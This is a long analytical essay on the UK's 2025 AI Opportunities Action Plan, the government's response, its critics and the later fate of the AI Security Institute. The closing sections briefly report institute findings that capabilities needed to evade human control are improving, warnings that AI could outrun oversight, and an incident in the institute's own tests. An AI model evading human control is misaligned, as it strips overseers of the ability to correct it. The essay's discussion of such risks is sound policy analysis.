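# The UK's 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan and its turn toward growth

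## What the plan recommended and what the government accepted

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) makes 50 recommendations for building up the United Kingdom's artificial intelligence industry and getting AI into wider use in businesses and public services. The technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote it for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and Keir Starmer's Labour government published it on 13 January 2025. On the same day the government published *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), which gives an answer and a delivery date for each recommendation.

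Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, acknowledged the change of emphasis in a written statement to Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). He said Britain had led the world on AI safety and now had a responsibility to lead in seizing AI's opportunities.

### From Bletchley Park to the commission

Kyle's Conservative predecessors had built most of the safety record he had in mind. On 1 and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government (2023) described it as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

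Clifford had helped to organise the summit as one of Sunak's two representatives, and a week later he described the results to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He said nine leading developers of language models had agreed to let a group of allied governments test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford thought the state had to be involved because companies do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. He also worried about competition. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, and he expected commercial pressure to make such long testing much harder next time. He defined safety broadly, counting both bias in AI systems and help for a terrorist trying to build a bioweapon as risks.

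Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which grew out of the government's existing Frontier AI Taskforce, on the summit's last day. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its job was to test new frontier models before and after release for harms ranging from misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The testing depended on the companies' agreement.

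Labour proposed to back it with legislation. The party's 2024 manifesto, quoted by Computer Weekly, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Kyle had already said in February 2024 that a Labour government would legally oblige AI companies to share information about their testing, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* by the law firm Bird & Bird. Labour won the election on 4 July. But when King Charles set out the new government's legislative programme on 17 July, he said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Euronews (2024) reported that he named no bill, although observers had widely expected one. Bird & Bird found nothing in the speech or the briefing notes about what the expected frontier AI bill would contain.

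Kyle commissioned the plan on 26 July 2024, nine days after the speech. In the terms of reference, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), he asked Clifford for a roadmap to "capture the opportunities of AI to enhance growth and productivity". Clifford was to consider how Britain could build a globally competitive AI sector, how AI could raise productivity and change the way citizens deal with the state, and the data, infrastructure, procurement and regulatory reform needed for adoption. The list did not include safety, and Clifford focused on growth because Kyle had asked him to.

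Kyle wanted the recommendations by September, according to the UK government's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, and he set up an AI Opportunities Unit inside DSIT to carry them out. Clifford's formal term as reviewer ended on 3 September, and the government published the plan four months later. Drafting evidently continued for much of that time, since the drafters consulted one source on 3 December 2024, according to a footnote. The plan was published as an independent report, though DSIT officials had helped to prepare it and Kyle wrote the foreword.

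### Clifford's roles and interests

Clifford came to the review from venture capital, as co-founder and chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which brings would-be founders together and backs their companies. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. The UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists his AI posts with dates. He represented the prime minister on the summit from August to November 2023, joined AISI's advisory board the day after the summit closed, led the review from July to September 2024, and became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, an unpaid post, on the day the plan was published. The same document also refers to him as AISI's vice-chair. He was therefore on the safety institute's advisory board while he wrote the growth plan.

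Clifford also held direct stakes in about 40 companies, including several in AI or computing, such as Helsing, which makes military AI, and the San Francisco Compute Company. DSIT's published terms for the review had one sentence on conflicts of interest, under which officials would work with him to identify and address them. DSIT attached far more detailed conditions to the adviser's post, but only after the recommendations were finished. He could make no new investments in AI, computing or digital-skills companies, he had to stay out of public procurement decisions, and he had to try to sell his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, for no more than their value when he signed. He had sold all his Faculty shares by February 2025.

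Clifford stepped down as adviser at the end of July 2025 to spend time with a sick family member, Research Live reported in *Government's AI adviser to depart for personal reasons*. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, succeeded him.

Clifford kept the ARIA chair, which led to a dispute in 2026. On 2 September it became public that he was joining Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA. Officials had known about the job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards with him in August, including recusal from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, according to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter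 of 4 September to the minister for AI. Three days later Clifford announced that he would give up the chair he had held since 2022, Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. He agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a replacement. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented the decision as his own. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, thought the facts fitted either version.

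This is some reason to look closely at recommendation 50, under which the government would strike deals with frontier AI companies, but none of it is evidence that he had a conflict when he wrote the plan. The holdings he declared in February 2025 did not include Anthropic, and he took the job almost twenty months after the plan was published.

### The three parts of the plan

Clifford divided the plan into foundations (recommendations 1 to 30), adoption (31 to 49) and what he called homegrown AI (recommendation 50).

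The foundations begin with compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Clifford asked for a long-term infrastructure plan within six months, backed by a ten-year investment commitment. He also wanted the government to expand the AI Research Resource, the publicly funded supercomputers that UK researchers and small firms can use for AI work, at least 20-fold by 2030.

In a footnote, Clifford assumed that AI's compute requirements would keep growing fourfold a year. A twentyfold expansion would cover only a little over two years of that growth, and covering five years would take a thousandfold expansion. Clifford more or less conceded this when he wrote that Britain needed to "run to stand still". He also expected each pound spent on AI chips in 2030 to buy eight times as much computation, so at 2030 prices twenty times the capacity would cost only about two and a half times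 as much as the original hardware, before any saving on power.

He wanted the state to own the smallest share of the country's compute, to serve national priorities and keep critical services running if the market failed. Private data centres in Britain and agreements with friendly countries would supply the rest. To get private data centres built, he proposed AI Growth Zones (recommendation 4), areas where developers would get faster planning approval and better access to power. He had in mind places that already had energy capacity, such as post-industrial towns, and suggested starting at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

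Recommendations 7 to 13 deal with data, mostly through the National Data Library, the government's planned route for opening public-sector data to researchers and companies. Clifford wanted ministers to pick at least five valuable public datasets quickly and to pay to create new ones. He also wanted them to offer data and compute together to researchers and startups deciding whether to set up in Britain. Under Recommendation 13, bodies such as the BBC, the British Library and the Natural History Museum would pool copyright-cleared material, which Britain would license to AI developers around the world.

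The plan presents safety as another foundation for growth, in a chapter on regulation and trust. Recommendation 23 was to keep supporting and expanding AISI. Clifford added that the government must quickly clarify how it would regulate frontier models, and that a top priority of any such rules should be to preserve the trust and collaboration AISI had built. Recommendation 24 concerned copyright. Clifford wanted British rules on text and data mining to be "at least as competitive as the EU". Text and data mining means copying large numbers of works so that a computer can analyse them, which is also how developers train AI models.

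Clifford proposed giving existing regulators, such as those for medicines or transport, money for AI expertise (recommendation 25) and instructions from their parent departments to enable safe AI innovation (26). He also wanted more "sandboxes", trials in which a firm can test a product under a regulator's supervision (27). Every regulator would have to publish a yearly account of what it had done for AI-driven growth (28). If that failed to change regulators' behaviour, he suggested a much more radical step, creating a central body that could legally override a sector's own rules to license pilot AI products and would take on the liability itself. He also recommended investment in assurance, meaning tools and services for checking that AI systems work as their makers claim (29).

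In the adoption chapter, Clifford complains that government AI projects, even good ones, stay small and isolated. For the public sector, he recommended a routine he called "Scan, Pilot, Scale" (31 to 42). Scanning means knowing what AI can do and where it might help. Each of the government's five "missions" (headline goals such as economic growth) would get an AI lead, and officials would talk regularly to suppliers about what was coming. In the pilot stage, teams would build prototypes or buy them on small, quick contracts, with more paperwork only for larger sums. To staff this, he wanted pay for AI specialists to reach at least 75% of private-sector rates. A central service with its own funding would then spread successful pilots nationally. His model was an NHS fund that had put £21 million into AI diagnostic tools through twelve imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts, instead of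 leaving each trust to buy its own.

Recommendation 50 is the most interventionist. Clifford wanted a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI by making concentrated bets on particular companies and fields of research. It could invest directly, form joint ventures, find data centre sites, open up public datasets, recruit founders from abroad and make introductions to the security services. In return, the state would expect a share of the economic gains and some influence over how companies govern frontier AI. Clifford cited as precedents the agencies that steered industry in Japan and Singapore in the 1960s, which is unusual in a British growth plan.

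### How much the government accepted

Commentators at the time mostly reported that the government had accepted every recommendation. The law firm Clifford Chance wrote in *Unpacking the UK's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the government had endorsed all 50, and another law firm, Osborne Clarke, described it as "accepting all 50" in *The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Starmer's wording was looser in his foreword to the response, where he was "happy to endorse" the plan and take its recommendations forward. The response uses the phrase "in full" only about the adoption chapter, and even there the government wrote only that it intended to accept the recommendations in full.

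In the table at the end of its response, the government marked 47 recommendations "Agree" and two "Partially agree", and gave no verdict on one.

The government partially agreed with two recommendations. On recommendation 13, the British media dataset, it said officials would talk to industry about what role government might play. On recommendation 21, Clifford had pointed out that graduates of the Indian Institutes of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University did not qualify for Britain's visa for high-potential graduates, and he wanted new or stronger routes for people like them. The government replied that they could apply for other visas. On recommendation 24, which concerned copyright, the government said only that it had launched a consultation. It gave the delivery date as the end of 2024, two weeks before the response came out.

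That leaves the 47. In a fair number of cases the government agreed to something weaker than Clifford had proposed.

| Recommendation | What Clifford asked for | What the government promised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A long-term infrastructure plan with a ten-year investment commitment | A compute strategy and a ten-year roadmap |
| 3 | Programme directors with wide freedom to allocate public compute | "Mission-focused plans" for allocating it |
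| 28 | A duty on all regulators to report yearly on enabling AI innovation | A request to report, for regulators with significant AI activities |
| 36 | AI salaries of at least 75% of private-sector rates | To "build on" existing work to hire AI talent |
| 42 | Compulsory shared standards and reusable code | The same "whenever appropriate" |
| 50 | A unit able to invest directly in companies | A "function" to partner with companies, with no mention of direct investment |

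Budget timing explains some of these differences. DSIT could not commit ten years of money in January 2025 because the Treasury was due to settle departmental budgets in a Spending Review that spring, and the government wrote that it would continue developing its policy until then. This explains the response on the roadmap, and perhaps why the government did not address salaries and investment. It does not explain the response to recommendation 28. There, the government turned a duty into a request, which costs nothing and leaves the choice with the regulator. It also left out the yearly interval and any mention of Clifford's central licensing body.

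For thirteen of the 47 recommendations (7 to 12, 20, 33, 38 to 41, and 44), departments undertook only to explore, scope or consider what Clifford had proposed. Six of those are the National Data Library recommendations, to which the government gave the same answer, word for word. DSIT's entire reply to recommendation 43, to "procure smartly" from AI companies, was that it would procure smartly. For twelve of the fourteen recommendations from 31 to 44, the delivery date is when DSIT would give an update.

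The government gave firm answers to other recommendations. It named Culham as the first AI Growth Zone, with a data centre that would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 500, provided it could agree terms with a private partner. It adopted the twentyfold target for the AI Research Resource and promised a new supercomputer that would at least double the existing capacity. It also went further than Clifford had asked on recommendation 23, which called for continued support for AISI and clarity about regulation and had a delivery date of spring 2025. DSIT left the funding to the Spending Review, but it promised to consult on legislation covering the next generation of the most powerful models and said it intended to establish AISI in law.

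## The arguments for and against putting growth first

Clifford defended the focus on growth in the opening pages of the plan. He wrote that nobody could be certain what AI would look like in ten years, but that experts on balance expected rapid progress to continue. He thought Britain ran a much greater risk by "underinvesting and underpreparing" than by doing too much, and he called backing AI in these conditions an "asymmetric bet".

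| | AI progress continues | AI progress slows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain invests | Britain has a stake in advanced AI and helps to shape it | Britain still gains from using existing AI, and keeps the infrastructure and the trained people |
| Britain does not invest | Other countries make the decisions about science, technology and work | Clifford does not discuss this case; presumably Britain saves some money |

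The case for investing in AI assumes that investing too little would do Britain much more harm than investing too much. If Britain invests and progress slows, it will have overspent on things that are still useful, whereas holding back while progress continues may leave it without a second chance to take part.

Clifford put no probabilities or costs on any of this, so his argument is a good reason to invest something, but a minister could not use it to decide how much. He was also a little too optimistic about how the investment would fare if progress slows. If AI chips improve as fast as he assumed, those bought in 2025 would lose most of their value in five years. AI has kept advancing quickly since he wrote, so he looks right about the direction of the technology. It is less clear that British investment would bring the influence he expected.

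### Makers and takers

Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". A maker has its own companies at the frontier, which give it a share of the profits and some control over how the systems behave, while a taker buys AI from abroad and accepts it largely as it is. He included safety in that control, since whoever builds the systems also decides how to make them safe. Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, likewise asked whose values would shape the technology. On this view, growth is partly a route to safety, because developers have more reason to listen to a country that matters to their business.

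The best British example of influence up to then, AISI, doesn't quite fit this argument, because it earned its influence by testing models from companies that Britain did not own. Clifford himself credited AISI with giving Britain significant and growing international influence. A supporter could answer that AISI saw only what those companies agreed to show it, and that a government with a stake in a developer might be able to insist on seeing more.

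Clifford did not expect the market to produce a British challenger on its own, especially in the next two or three years, because the leading companies were so far ahead. He therefore invoked Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and Singapore's Economic Development Board. He mentioned them in half a sentence and did not say which of their methods he had in mind. In the 1960s MITI steered finance and foreign technology towards Japanese companies and shielded them from competition, while the Singaporean board mostly persuaded foreign multinationals to build factories there. Recommendation 50 leaves room for both approaches, since the new unit could back British startups or partner with existing frontier companies, most of which were American.

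Starmer presented the growth agenda as a correction to Sunak's approach. He praised the previous government for creating AISI and promised to make AI safe, but said the state shouldn't "focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". He said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it, so that any rules would be proportionate and grounded in science. Testing first makes sense if early rules are likely to target the wrong dangers. But it also needs a stopping point, and Starmer did not say what test result would justify a law.

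Some supporters were more impatient. In *The New AI Action Plan Offers the UK a Way*, Tony Blair and William Hague (2025) wanted ministers to fund projects without the usual Treasury business cases, which they thought poorly suited to judging investments in technology. The two had led the Labour and Conservative parties against each other, so the plan had backing from both sides of politics. In *UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan Offers a Promising Pathway*, a statement for the Center for Data Innovation think tank, Bhatti (2025) listed an excessive focus on AI safety among Britain's earlier missteps. Clifford, by contrast, treated AISI as one of the country's assets.

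### The figures behind the case

Clifford wrote that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030. He cited *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), which the consultancy Public First wrote for Google. Public First stated that Google had supplied no extra data and did not endorse its estimates, but Google's managing director for the UK and Ireland promoted the £400 billion figure in the report's foreword.

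Public First started from an American database of about 17,000 work tasks in some 800 occupations. It had a large language model judge how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least half. It then weighted the tasks by their importance to each occupation, combined the results using American employment and wage figures, and converted them to British occupations. It assumed, based on the history of earlier technologies, that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years.

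So the estimate combines a language model's assessment of tasks with an assumption about speed. Ten years from 2023 is 2033, and Public First's account of its method does not state what share of the effect it expected by 2030. Google's *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023) said the gain would come "under the right conditions", a qualification that Clifford dropped. Ebrahimi (2023) pointed out in *Google*, an article for The National, that the estimate also left out the effects on some jobs and businesses.

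The Public First report also included Google's requests to the British government. Google asked for more public computing capacity and complained that regulators had too little incentive to consider the benefits of new technology. Clifford also recommended more public computing capacity and made a similar complaint about regulators. Many people in British technology held both views, so the overlap is weak evidence of Google's influence. Still, Clifford should have told readers in the text that his only estimate for the whole economy came from a report commissioned by a company that sells AI, rather than leaving them to learn it from the report's title in a footnote.

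At the launch the government gave a different estimate, that AI could raise productivity by 1.5% a year, worth £47 billion annually for a decade, according to *Keir Starmer Outlines Vision for AI-Driven Growth* (2025), a newsletter item from the NFDA, a car dealers' trade body. If each £47 billion comes on top of the last, the economy would be £329 billion larger after seven years. Public First had projected more than £400 billion over the seven years from 2023 to 2030.

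A bigger problem is that both numbers measure the gains from using AI, not what the plan would add. British businesses would have adopted a good deal of AI without any plan, and they could have done so with American models. The £400 billion therefore supports the adoption chapter at most, not the goal of making Britain an AI maker rather than an AI taker.

Clifford's claim that AI assistants free "up to 20%" of an employee's time has even less support. His source is "Business leader interviews, August 2024", with no names, questions or number of interviews. He gave the same source for the claim that AI cuts the time needed to finish documents in professional services by 20% to 80%. Public First had cited better evidence, from experiments in which AI made programmers 55% more productive and helped customer support agents resolve cases 14% faster. These results cover particular tasks and are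 hard to convert into a share of the working week, but a reader can at least check them. AI has improved so much since 2024 that the real saving may now exceed 20% in many jobs, but the interviews would still be poor evidence for it.

### The reactions of January 2025

All seven experts in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan* welcomed some part of the plan. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, gave the most detailed criticism. She agreed that Britain should shape AI, and welcomed the promise of better-resourced regulators and the use of government purchasing to influence the market. But she worried about public confidence. She warned ministers about past backlash against the sharing of medical data, and wanted departments to publish what had failed in their pilots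 as well as what had worked. She also asked the government to look beyond "a narrow subset of extreme risks" and prepare for AI's broader harms, whereas Bhatti thought there had been too much safety policy already.

The groups most concerned with extreme risks seem to have said little about the plan that month. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI do not appear to have issued prominent statements, though they may have commented less visibly. This may be because the government had just repeated its promise to consult on a frontier AI bill, which probably mattered more to them than data centres did.

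Researchers and engineers mostly welcomed the plan but warned about its risks. Anthony Cohn, a professor of computer science at Leeds, told the Science Media Centre that people should stay closely involved wherever AI does safety-critical work, because it is hard to know when generative AI will fail. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for IT, wanted strong technical standards for frontier AI. He also credited Clifford with recognising that safety and proportionate regulation could be a British strength. In *The UK government wants to unleash AI’s huge potential*, Rogoyski (2025) also welcomed the plan and raised safety and privacy risks.

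Cohn also had doubts about the growth side. Clifford wanted Britain to train tens of thousands of AI professionals by 2030, but Cohn called a scholarship scheme for 100 students "a drop in the ocean". A PhD takes about four years, so universities would have had to recruit almost at once, while high visa fees and health charges were putting off foreign applicants. The Adam Smith Institute's *If the UK wants AI Action*, from the free-market right, complained that Labour was doing too little. It noted that companies had promised, but not yet invested, the £14 billion for data centres that Starmer announced.

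Others objected to how Clifford had produced the plan. Gina Neff, a Cambridge academic, called it a "one man show" on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, and complained that Labour had gone back to the same technology advisers as the Conservatives. This overstates how alone he was. DSIT officials helped him, and the Open Data Institute's *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver* said that the institute had contributed at the consultation stage and was pleased to see its ideas on the National Data Library reflected. But consulting interested organisations is not the same as asking the public, and the University of Birmingham's *The UK’s AI Action Plan* called public trust a "major blind spot".

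### Appetite for risk and the regulators

Just Security's *Throwing Caution to the Wind* was one of the harshest early criticisms of the plan. It compared the proposed UK Sovereign AI unit with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which puts public money into military startups, and argued that both took a venture capitalist's attitude to risk. Investors can accept that many bets will fail, but a government also has to protect people from foreseeable harm, and the article called for thorough impact assessments before the government introduced new systems. It also said that Clifford's passages on oversight lacked detail, and questioned why ministers were relying so heavily on AI when it might soon plateau. AI has not plateaued, but the argument about oversight does not depend on whether it does.

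Some of this criticism mixes up different risks. Clifford asked for tolerance of "scientific and technical risk" in investment, where the main danger is that taxpayers lose money on failed research. For public services, he wanted robust evaluation of each pilot, with published results. Just Security also quoted Starmer's complaint that fear of a "small risk" makes people miss a massive opportunity, but he was talking about caution inside public services, not the dangers of frontier models. These are decent replies, although even a small pilot can hurt people if the system makes bad decisions about them.

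Recommendation 28 is harder to defend in this way, because the central licensing body would have a "higher risk tolerance" than the regulators it overrode. Patients, passengers or customers would bear the extra risk. A Pinsent Masons lawyer quoted in Just Security warned that a regulator might be sidelined for protecting rights when the government wanted innovation. Marcus was concerned about giving regulators growth goals at all, because the public may stop trusting a watchdog that does not seem to put protection first. Clifford's suggested measures give her some support. Regulators would report how quickly they issued guidance and licences and what they spent on AI work, but not how much harm they prevented, so a regulator could improve its figures by checking less.

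Clifford's best defence is that he attached conditions. Ministers would turn to the body only if yearly reporting had failed, they could begin with a few products at small scale, and the body would carry the liability. Slow approval also harms people, such as patients waiting for a diagnostic tool that works. That seems a reasonable case for faster licensing, but it is a weaker case for overriding a specialist regulator, because liability compensates people only after something has gone wrong. A single body would also need to understand medicine, transport and every other field in which it issued licences.

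The argument was not very urgent, because the UK government's response left the body out. The Future Governance Forum's *The AI opportunity* described the promise on reporting as modest, but partly an advantage because of an earlier concern that several regulators would send companies forms asking for similar information.

### Dependence on American companies

In *Code Dependency* (2026), Eleanor Shearer of the think tank Common Wealth and Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute accepted more of Clifford's reasoning than most critics did. They evidently wrote the article early in 2025, though Renewal, a centre-left journal, published it in June 2026. They agreed with Clifford that the market would not deliver what Britain needed and that the state should step in, but they doubted that national champions were the answer.

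They argue that advanced AI needs costly computing infrastructure controlled by a few very large technology companies, and that even supposedly open projects depend on them. A British champion would face the same pressures. It might end up behaving like OpenAI or Meta, or sell itself to an American company, as DeepMind did to Google in 2014. The public would then have supplied data and computing power to bring some AI development to Britain, but that development would still serve the same interests.

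Clifford's own wording gives this some support. He listed DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners" more than a decade after Google bought it. His category of "domestic" compute covers privately owned data centres in Britain, whatever the owner's nationality. Vantage Data Centers, an American company, was to provide £12 billion of the £14 billion that Starmer announced for data centres.

A supporter would reply that Britain benefits simply from hosting data centres and laboratories, because they create work there and their staff may go on to found British companies. Shearer and Davies also warned of a public subsidy with nothing demanded in return, but recommendation 50 did require something in return for the state's help. The warning applies better to the UK government's response, in which ministers wrote of a chance to "secure a stake", then listed four kinds of help for companies and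 no obligations for them.

Shearer and Davies wanted explicit conditions, such as public ownership stakes, shared access to private datasets or the open-source release of models. They also suggested that Britain become a "fast follower", waiting to see which innovations proved valuable and then finding cheaper ways to reproduce them. They took encouragement from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had just caused technology shares to fall.

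Clifford's bet compares only investing with holding back, so it leaves out this option. A follower could gain much of the £400 billion by using AI well, without the cost of competing at the frontier. But it would give up early influence over how the best systems work. It would also depend on the leaders letting others use their systems or learn from them, and the leaders might stop. Clifford and his critics on the left probably disagree mainly about how much weight to give that danger.

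### Whether the bet covers harm from AI

In Clifford's bet, Britain either benefits from AI progress or misses out on it. He does not consider the possibility that progress continues and Britain gets its stake, but the technology still does serious damage.

The word "underpreparing" could cover that. Clifford wrote elsewhere in the plan that the government must protect people from the most significant risks, and he wanted AISI to expand its research on testing, safety and the resilience of society. But he did not define the word, and the sentences after it are about the benefits of using AI and the value of having a stake in it. None of his 50 recommendations would test the country's readiness for an AI emergency or give ministers powers to deal with one.

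*Preparing for AI emergencies*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposals for fuller preparation. The centre wanted the government to have secure access to information about threats from frontier AI, and wanted the government and companies to manage known threats. It also called for regular tests of how the whole of society would respond, with leading AI companies taking part, and for strong legal powers to direct those companies during an acute incident. AISI's testing contributes to the first proposal, but Britain would need legislation for most of the others. Clifford mentioned such legislation only when he asked for clarity about how the government would regulate frontier models.

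Supporters can argue that British restraint would not make the world much safer. American and Chinese companies would keep building powerful models, and Britain would have less say in how they did it. This is a strong argument against staying out of AI, but neither it nor Clifford's bet settles whether investment should come with binding safety rules, which is the question most of the safety critics cared about. If anything, the aim of being "the best state partner" to frontier companies gives ministers a reason to delay rules those companies dislike.

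Much of the disagreement so far is about priorities, but two of the disputed questions are factual. The first is whether safety work weakened after January 2025. The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) reported that Starmer had "poured resources" into AISI, which suggests the government did not simply neglect safety, but it could fund more testing while placing fewer obligations on AI companies. The second is whether the plan produces growth that Britain would not otherwise have had.

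## Whether safety lost ground

The government made three promises under recommendation 23, all due in spring 2025. It settled AISI's funding in June 2025. By early December 2026, it had apparently not opened the consultation on a frontier AI bill, and AISI was still an ordinary part of a government department rather than a statutory body (one that exists under an Act of Parliament).

### From safety to security

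Before any of this was due, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Onwurah ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He also ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, which he said DSIT was covering through other programmes.

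Kyle was only partly right when he said in his written statement of the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the team had "always focussed on" these priorities. Sunak's launch announcement had listed social harms such as bias and misinformation among the risks AISI would examine, and Clifford had told MPs that he counted bias as a safety problem.

"Security" usually suggests danger from hostile people, whereas "safety" also covers systems that go wrong by themselves. Kyle kept that second danger in the remit. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come both from people misusing models and from the models themselves. AISI later funded research into the latter. It also studied how chatbots change people's opinions, which is closer to the old worry about misinformation than to weapons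 or fraud. So AISI lost less of its work than the new name suggested, and the main loss was its work on bias.

AI Now, an American research institute, read the change as a turn towards the military. It pointed to AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, and expected the government to concentrate on using frontier AI in defence and national security. It warned that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities that could endanger the country. Kyle said the laboratory helped AISI assess scientific capabilities with both civilian and military uses. The partnership fits either reading, but AISI's later publications look much more like testing for dangers than preparing weapons.

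The timing of Kyle's announcement also made people suspicious. Three days earlier, on 11 February, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which France, China and dozens of other countries signed. The government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Critics suspected that Starmer wanted to please Donald Trump's new administration, whose vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit he was there to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

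There is little evidence that the plan led to the renaming. Kyle did open his statement to Parliament with the plan, and wrote that its benefits were possible only if Britain mitigated the risks. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, which it credited to the new Sovereign AI Unit, so ministers were presenting security and growth together. But Clifford had asked for more of AISI's existing research and had not asked for a new name or a narrower remit.

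American politics explains better than the plan does why Kyle made a point of saying that AISI did not work on freedom of speech. Free speech was hardly an issue in the British debate about the plan, but Vance attacked European restrictions on it at the same Munich conference on the same day. This evidence is also circumstantial, and the two explanations are compatible, since a government seeking American investment would have had reason to avoid a quarrel over the word "safety".

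### AISI's money

The Spending Review gave AISI £240 million. If that covers the three years for which the review set day-to-day budgets, it comes to £80 million a year. Sunak's government had started AISI's predecessor, the taskforce, with £100 million in 2023, so Labour at least did not leave it short of money. On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced a further £120 million, half the Spending Review amount, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*.

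AISI may receive more money. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions another £500 million from the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It gives no breakdown, so AISI's share could be small, and the £120 million may be part of the total.

Some safety money went elsewhere. In a written statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, listed £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan for two new programmes (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). One is on AI biosecurity. The other is meant to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely unsupervised. Clifford had not recommended anything like the programme on AI agents.

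Ministers were spending considerably more on growth than on safety. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a record of a Lords exchange on 16 June 2026, the government was putting £1.6 billion into Britain's own AI capabilities. But safety funding rose after January 2025, so it is difficult to argue from the budget that ministers had lost interest in safety.

### What AISI could do with it

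Narayan (2026) reports in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI had over a hundred technical experts by October 2026. A year earlier, Narayan (2025) said in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. Both numbers are weak evidence of the quality of the work, and the findings are better evidence.

In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published tests measuring the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete. That length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the most recent models were well above the trend. The institute also compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.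 For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This matters for regulation because a safeguard that only a closed model's developer can apply may protect the public for less than a year.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. About a week later, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, and the technology secretary cited AISI's testing of Mythos in a warning to British companies, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Jarvis, 2026). In its *Frontier AI trends report* of December 2025, quoted by the House of Lords Library, AISI wrote that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, AISI also supports outside research, through a consortium called the Alignment Project, into making AI systems pursue the goals people give them. The consortium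 is distributing up to £27 million.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 21 July 2026 and broke up DSIT. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, as did responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, reported that Narayan would now attend cabinet. The same department therefore both tests AI for dangers and promotes its use across government, as DSIT did, but AISI is now closer to the prime minister.

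On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter he had received from AISI's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also said current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these would be adequate for much more capable systems. The government had asked AISI to publish the letter, which it probably would not have done if it had lost interest in safety.

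AISI had some trouble of its own. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had left, according to an article in PoliticsHome. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked to meet AISI almost two months earlier and had only just received confirmation. One of the incidents Narayan described to Parliament that month had happened in AISI's own tests. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, then began tightening its limits on internet access and adding live monitoring.

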